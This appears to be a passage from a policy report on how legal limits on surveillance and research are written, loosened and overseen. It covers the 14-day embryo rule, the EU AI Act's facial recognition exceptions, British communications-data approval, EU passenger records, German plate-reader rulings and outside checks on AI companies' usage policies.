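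The time limit on keeping embryos has not changed. A licence cannot authorise keeping an embryo after the primitive streak, the first visible sign of the body's future axis, appears. The act treats this as happening no later than 14 days after the embryo's creation began, not counting any time it spends frozen. The limit is in the body of the act, regulations cannot change it, and Parliament kept it when it rewrote much of the law in 2008.

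For most of its history the 14-day limit did not restrict researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit, which American researchers follow as a professional guideline. The limit's first 26 years are therefore weak evidence that a number written into an act can withstand pressure, and the years since 2016 are a better test.

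The HFEA has now recommended extending the limit to 28 days, which would require a new act. Supporters argue that researchers know little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when the heart and nervous system begin to form and many pregnancies fail. After about 28 days, researchers can study tissue donated after abortions. Opponents reply that the 14-day limit has a biological basis, since an embryo rarely splits into twins after the primitive streak appears. They add that if legislators move the limit as soon as scientists can reach it, the public has little reason to trust the next one.

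As in New Hampshire, a definition leaves some work outside the rule. The embryo-like structures that scientists can now build from stem cells are not embryos under the act. Researchers in Britain published a voluntary code for this work in 2024.

### Live facial recognition in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition, or other systems that identify people at a distance by their bodies, in public places, subject to listed exceptions. The list of exceptions became shorter between the first draft and the final law.

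| | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Final act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and missing people | Specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | Specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people |
| Threats | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | The same threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable |
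| Suspects | 32 categories of crime, borrowed from the European arrest warrant law | 16 categories, listed in the act's own Annex II |
| Minimum for the longest possible sentence | Three years | Four years |

In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted for a complete ban on live use. The governments wanted exceptions, and the 16 crimes were part of the compromise. The annex includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery, environmental crime, and trafficking in people, drugs and weapons. It leaves out fraud, corruption, computer crime and helping people enter a country illegally, all of which the 2021 proposal would have covered.

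Halving the number of crimes on the list probably reduced the permitted uses by much less than half. It still includes drug trafficking, and about four in five American wiretaps concern drugs. If European police have similar priorities, drug trafficking is the entry they would use most.

Naming the crimes in an annex closed one route for growth. Under the 2021 draft, an amendment to the arrest warrant law might have changed who could be searched for by camera. But the final act still depends on the maximum sentences in national law. A member state whose maximum sentence for an environmental crime is three years could bring that crime within the exception by raising the maximum to four.

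The exceptions apply only where a member state passes a law to allow them, and each state may allow fewer of them. They also cover only live use. Police who run the same software on recorded footage follow separate rules for high-risk systems, which do not limit them to the 16 crimes, so a force that cannot scan a crowd for a suspected fraudster may be able to search the footage afterwards.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III, the act's list of high-risk systems, by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object within a set period. It cannot amend the list of crimes in Annex II, or the bans and their exceptions, this way. To add a seventeenth crime, it would have to propose a new regulation and win the approval of Parliament and of a qualified majority of governments, normally 15 of the 27 states with 65 percent of the EU's population.

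Each year the Commission must also assess whether the list of banned practices and Annex III need amending, and report to Parliament and the governments. Nothing lapses if the report lacks detail, so opponents of an exception don't get the leverage a sunset clause would give them, but they can use the review to ask for evidence each year.

The Commission proposed the first package of amendments in November 2025. It mainly postponed the rules on high-risk systems and left the facial recognition exceptions alone. In the 2026 negotiations, both Parliament and the governments backed a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Neither the delay nor the new ban lengthens the list of crimes for which facial recognition is allowed. But a proposal about deadlines became an opportunity to change the list of banned practices, and a future proposal could add exceptions in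 the same way.

### What it takes to change each rule

The table ranks the devices from the easiest to loosen to the hardest, going by the formal steps.

| Device | Example | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Annex open to delegated acts | High-risk uses in the AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object |
| List open to regulations | British embryo research purposes | A minister, and each House in a single vote |
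| Closed wording or a number in an ordinary act | The 14-day limit; New Hampshire's nine purposes | Both chambers, through a full bill |
| Closed wording with constitutional backing | German toll data | Parliament, with a possible challenge in the Constitutional Court |
| Closed list in an EU regulation | The 16 crimes in the AI Act | The Commission, Parliament and a qualified majority of governments |
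| Deletion, for data already destroyed | New Hampshire's three minutes | Nobody can restore it |

For future data, New Hampshire's deletion rule belongs in the third row, because an ordinary bill could raise three minutes to 180 days.

Formal procedures explain only part of why some limits have held and others haven't. Changing the American wiretap list also takes an act of Congress, yet the list has kept growing, probably in part because few people notice one more crime in a long one. Loosening the 14-day limit or the three-minute rule means replacing one number with a larger one, which opponents can spot more easily.

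## Outside approval, court review and published records

A narrow list gives little protection if the people it restricts also decide whether each use fits. For almost two decades, an official at a British public body who wanted someone's phone records usually needed only the approval of a more senior person in the same organisation.

### Britain's move away from self-approval

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 covered two powers that many public bodies came to use. One was obtaining communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The other was directed surveillance, which means secretly watching or following a person, usually in public.

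The act let the police, the intelligence agencies, customs and the tax authority obtain communications data, and let ministers add other bodies by order. In 2002 ministers proposed adding seven government departments, every local council and various agencies. They withdrew the plan after a public outcry and brought in a narrower version the next year. By 2008, according to press reports, 792 organisations, including 474 councils, could use some power under the act.

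Councils used surveillance for new kinds of investigation, although the listed purposes stayed the same. One purpose was preventing or detecting crime, however minor, and councils deal with offences such as littering and dog fouling. In 2008 council officials in Poole, England, secretly followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. The parents learned of it only because the council told them. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, ruled in 2010 that the council had acted unlawfully.

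Councils seem to have used communications data more carefully. Local Government Lawyer's *Report praises council use of communications data for investigations* reports that Sir Paul Kennedy, the commissioner who oversaw its use, denied media reports that councils were requesting it over dog fouling or littering. Trading standards teams typically wanted it to catch people who cheated consumers or sold counterfeit goods.

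The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 required councils, from November that year, to get a magistrate's approval before following someone, using an informant or obtaining communications data. A separate order limited directed surveillance to crimes that can bring at least six months in prison, plus underage sales of alcohol and tobacco, according to the official notes on *Regulation of surveillance*. Councils could therefore no longer follow people for littering or dog fouling, which bring only fines. The position is less clear for a false address on a school form, because a council could try to treat it as fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison.

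Councils used surveillance less after they began to need a magistrate's approval, but the requirement may not have been the reason. One borough had authorised directed surveillance 47 times between 2010 and the change, and not once in the next 16 months, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Chief Surveillance Commissioner warns on knowledge among magistrates of RIPA*. The commissioner, Sir Christopher Rose, said the steady decline among councils "may, or may not" have resulted from the new requirement. Law-enforcement agencies did not need a magistrate's approval, yet their directed surveillance fell from about 20,000 authorisations a year to about 6,000 in the decade to 2017, according to the *Annual Report 2017* of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which now oversees these powers. Some councils did call the magistrate a hurdle, but inspectors also found that a government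 department had taken over benefit-fraud cases, and that councils preferred to investigate openly and were short of money.

The magistrate rule covered hardly any requests for communications data, because Parliament applied it to councils but let police forces approve their own requests. Public bodies issued 514,608 notices and authorisations in 2013, of which police forces accounted for 87.7 percent and councils for 0.3 percent (Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities making little use of communications data powers*).

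| Period | Who approved police requests for communications data | Who approved council requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2012 | A senior officer in the force | A senior council official |
| 2012 to 2019 | A senior officer in the force | A senior council official, then a magistrate |
| Since 2019 | A central office, except in urgent cases | The central office |

### Bodies that lost access and got it back

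Unlike the American wiretap list, the British list of authorised bodies has lost entries. Thirteen bodies lost access to communications data in February 2015, according to *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, the 2015 report of an independent review of surveillance. Some of them had used it in 2013, when Royal Mail issued 119 notices and authorisations, the Environment Agency 18 and the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, which guards nuclear sites, 11.

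The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 sets out in one schedule which bodies may obtain communications data and for what purposes, but ministers can amend the schedule by regulations. In 2020 they added five bodies, including the Environment Agency and the Civil Nuclear Constabulary. The Home Office amended the list again in 2026, and the changes took effect on 11 May (Digital Policy Alert's *Investigatory Powers (Communications Data) (Relevant Public Authorities) Regulations enter into force*).

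In December 2016 the EU Court of Justice, whose rulings then bound Britain, held that police generally need prior review by a court or independent body before they see communications data that companies must store. The government responded by creating the Office for Communications Data Authorisations. It opened in March 2019 with just over 100 staff in Manchester and Birmingham and moved more than 600 authorities to the new system that year, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. Its staff, who work for neither the police nor the councils, decide all but urgent requests. The intelligence agencies were at first outside the system, but now need outside approval for requests made solely to investigate serious crime.

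Independent approval has not reduced demand. Applications for communications data rose by 31.5 percent between 2020 and the end of 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), though the pandemic may have made 2020 a low starting point. IPCO counted just under 360,000 authorisations across all covert powers in 2023, and its judges refused few applications (*Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025)). These totals can't be compared with the 514,608 of 2013, because the older figure counted notices and one application can produce several. In 2014, 639 applications from councils and other minor users led to 4,625 notices and authorisations, according to the Independent Surveillance Review.

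As with American wiretaps, a small number of refusals does not necessarily mean that the approvers are lax. Outside approval clearly stopped a council manager or police inspector from deciding alone that a purpose was good enough.

The approvers depend on the government for both money and access. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 is £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before. IPCO has warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower decisions. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the commissioner did not get them until September 2024.

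The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 gave IPCO more to oversee by creating new rules for the intelligence agencies' use of large personal datasets, including those in which people have little expectation of privacy. But it also restored some regulators' power to demand communications data under their own laws for supervisory work, without going through the central office.

### Airline passengers and the EU's list of crimes

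A court can review a whole list of permitted uses, whereas outside approval covers one use at a time. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passenger name records, the details they hold about each booking, to a special unit in each member state. Authorities may use the records only against terrorism and 26 categories of serious crime, each with a maximum sentence of at least three years. In 2017, Belgium's Human Rights League challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the country's constitutional court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

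In June 2022 the EU court upheld the directive on condition that governments and police read its powers "restrictively" (CJEU press release, 2022). The judges treated the list of purposes as closed, so a member state could not add its own. They also required an objective link, even an indirect one, between the crime and air travel, according to EU Reporter. For example, armed robbery is on the list, but police could not use the records to look for a local gang that never flew. They probably could if the robbers had escaped by plane.

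The court also recognized that the three-year threshold is a poor test of seriousness because it uses the maximum sentence for a crime, not the minimum, so ordinary crimes can meet it in some countries. It told member states to exclude those crimes anyway. The ruling also bars authorities from processing records from all flights within the EU unless there is a terrorist threat, and generally requires them to delete records after six months if nothing connects the passenger to terrorism or serious crime (eucrim's *PNR Directive Valid if Limited to the "Strictly Necessary"*).

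The digital-rights network EDRi was disappointed that the directive itself had survived (*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, 2022). The ruling did not change the directive's wording, so an official who reads only its list of crimes will find no mention of a link to air travel. Each member state has to put the limits into its own law and practice. Belgium's constitutional court annulled parts of the national law in 2023.

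### Germany's plate-reader rulings

In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down laws in the states of Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein that let police check the plates of passing cars against "tracing files" without defining what those files contained. The judges objected that the laws' purpose depended on the files, whose contents could change continually and in ways nobody could foresee, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008). Police might, for instance, add people they wanted to watch and use the cameras to record their journeys. American departments that switch on ICE's hot list have the same problem.

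The judges described two ways to write a valid law. Legislators could allow the cameras for a broad purpose under strict conditions, or limit them to minor intrusions, such as looking for stolen cars, under looser conditions. Hesse passed a new law, but Schleswig-Holstein's interior minister, Lothar Hay, decided not to try again, saying that plate reading tied up officers who could do more useful work elsewhere.

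Ten years later the court reviewed the laws of Hesse, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg and found all three partly unconstitutional. It required four main changes, set out in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition pursuant to the Bavarian Police Act* (2019):

- Police may scan plates only to protect interests of considerable weight, such as life, liberty or valuable property.
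- They may check plates only against records relevant to the purpose of that particular scan.
- They must write down the basis for each decision to scan.
- They may reuse the data for another purpose only if that purpose would also have justified collecting it.

The rule on relevant records changed police practice as well as the law. Bavaria already built a separate file for each operation, but police in Baden-Württemberg and Hesse had checked plates against the same records whatever they were looking for, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions of the Länder Baden-Württemberg and Hesse on automatic number plate recognition* (2019).

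The court gave the states until the end of 2019 to change their laws. Bavaria's interior ministry responded to the ruling almost clause by clause in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Bestimmungen zu automatisierten Kennzeichenerkennungssystemen* (2019). The draft removed illegal border crossing as a ground for scanning number plates, limited the general clause to "significant" legal interests, and required each written order to name the files police would use.

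The ministry conceded less on where police could scan plates. The court had objected to scanning on transit routes throughout the state, far from any border. The ministry's draft replaced that phrase with European routes, which the court had accepted, and added all federal trunk roads, which reach most of Bavaria. The ministry argued that the law defines these roads precisely and that they carry long-distance traffic. This meets the court's demand for a clear limit better than its demand for a link to the border. The state's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, said the ruling had left the core of plate reading intact (Bayerische Staatsregierung), and he was largely right.

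Courts can also influence legislators outside their jurisdiction. Liechtenstein's government reworked a bill on automatic licence-plate readers after Switzerland's highest court ruled out storing licence plates that produced no match (Vaterland's *Automatisierte Fahrzeugfahndung*).

### When legislators answer back

Legislators can reverse a court's reading of an ordinary statute, but they must work within a ruling based on the constitution. In 2024 Germany's highest criminal court held that police may ask for the data of every phone connected to a mobile mast only when they suspect a particularly serious crime. The federal government aims to restore the earlier scope with a bill it sent to the upper house in May 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The bill would allow such searches for any crime of considerable significance,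 "in particular" those on the German wiretap list, so crimes outside that list could also qualify.

Plate reading is also expanding again. The 2025 coalition agreement calls for plate readers in "recording mode" (summarized in Federrath 2025). The Humanistische Union expects this to widen the federal rule, which now allows police to scan plates only to find or identify a suspect (*Frontalangriff auf unsere Grundrechte*).

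In Schleswig-Holstein, which gave up plate reading after 2008, the governing parties proposed in July 2026 to film drivers and use software to detect phones in their hands. If the software found one, police could read the plate and identify the driver (Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Schwarz-Grün will dich beim Autofahren filmen*). The 2018 ruling may allow this, because the judges said police can carry out checks without a specific reason on risky activities such as driving. But the proposal would let police run the cameras permanently wherever they catch unusually many offenders.

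### What published records reveal

Regular reports can show which entries on a list are used most. In 2022, drug offences were the most common crime behind British requests for communications data, according to IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers*. Drug offences are also the most common in the American wiretap reports. Counts by organisation show how often each of the bodies removed in 2015 had been requesting data.

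Records of results can also show that a tool works poorly. In Bavaria, 98 percent of the plate readers' alerts were false, partly because the software confused the letter I with the number 1, according to Humanistische Union's *Bundesverfassungsgerichtsurteil zur Kfz-Kennzeichenkontrolle*. The figure comes from the side that brought the case. The false-alert rates in Hesse and Baden-Württemberg were 93 and 92 percent.

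Official figures are often published late, and some are wrong. The commissioner sent the report for 2024 to the prime minister in July 2025, and Parliament published it that December. In 2025 IPCO also corrected a chart that had left out many applications (IPCO's *Correspondence*).

Search logs give more detail than yearly totals, but only if officers enter specific, truthful reasons. Suppose a log contains 1,000 searches, and officers entered "immigration" as the reason for 20 of them and only "investigation" for 200. The number of immigration searches could be anything from 20 to 220, or higher if some officers lied. Officers gave vague reasons like this for many Flock searches.

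Outside approval partly solves this problem, because an approver can send a vague request back before the search happens. The German duty to record reasons also helps, because a data protection officer or a judge can later compare the stated basis with what police did. Neither method catches a plausible lie, because that requires an inspector to examine the underlying case. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024.

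Legislators can expand or reduce reporting requirements without changing any permitted use. The German bill on phone-mast searches would require a separate yearly count of them, so the public would at least see the result of the wider rule. Schleswig-Holstein's proposal would exempt automated analysis of police data from reports to the state parliament. Schwarzbeck points out that the original bill had required those reports.

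### Checks on company policies

AI companies mostly approve their own exceptions. Neither OpenAI's published policy nor Anthropic's gives outsiders a role in approving them. Anthropic has an outside trust that helps choose its board, but the trust's published role does not include approving customers.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an outside ethics board that could influence its decisions but not veto them. In 2019 the company followed the board's recommendation and agreed to keep face recognition off its body cameras. In 2022 most of the board opposed even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced plans for such drones anyway, nine members resigned, and the company then paused the project. Axon followed the board's advice on face recognition for six years, but it needed no outside approval to change course, and by December 2025 police in Edmonton,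 Canada, were testing its body cameras with the technology.

Courts also do little to review company usage policies. Outsiders probably cannot enforce these policies, so cases that would test their wording rarely reach a judge. Anthropic's lawsuits were about whether the government could punish the company for its restrictions, not whether the company had applied them properly.

Companies sometimes hire outsiders to investigate a suspected breach of their terms. Microsoft's terms ban the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 the company said an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken these terms, though Microsoft could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's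 cloud. Microsoft commissioned a second review, led by a law firm, and in September it cut off some of the unit's services. The ban had not changed between the two reviews, but the second had the Guardian's reporting to work from.

Of the three checks, AI companies come closest to having published records. Old versions of their usage policies stay public, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish some information about the accounts they ban. But these records do not show which customers have exceptions to the policies.

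There appears to be no public outside audit of whether OpenAI or Anthropic follows its own usage policy, and neither company seems to publish a count of its exceptions. An AI company could state how many government customers have exceptions, and which rules it has relaxed for them, without revealing secrets. IPCO already publishes figures that include requests by British intelligence agencies.
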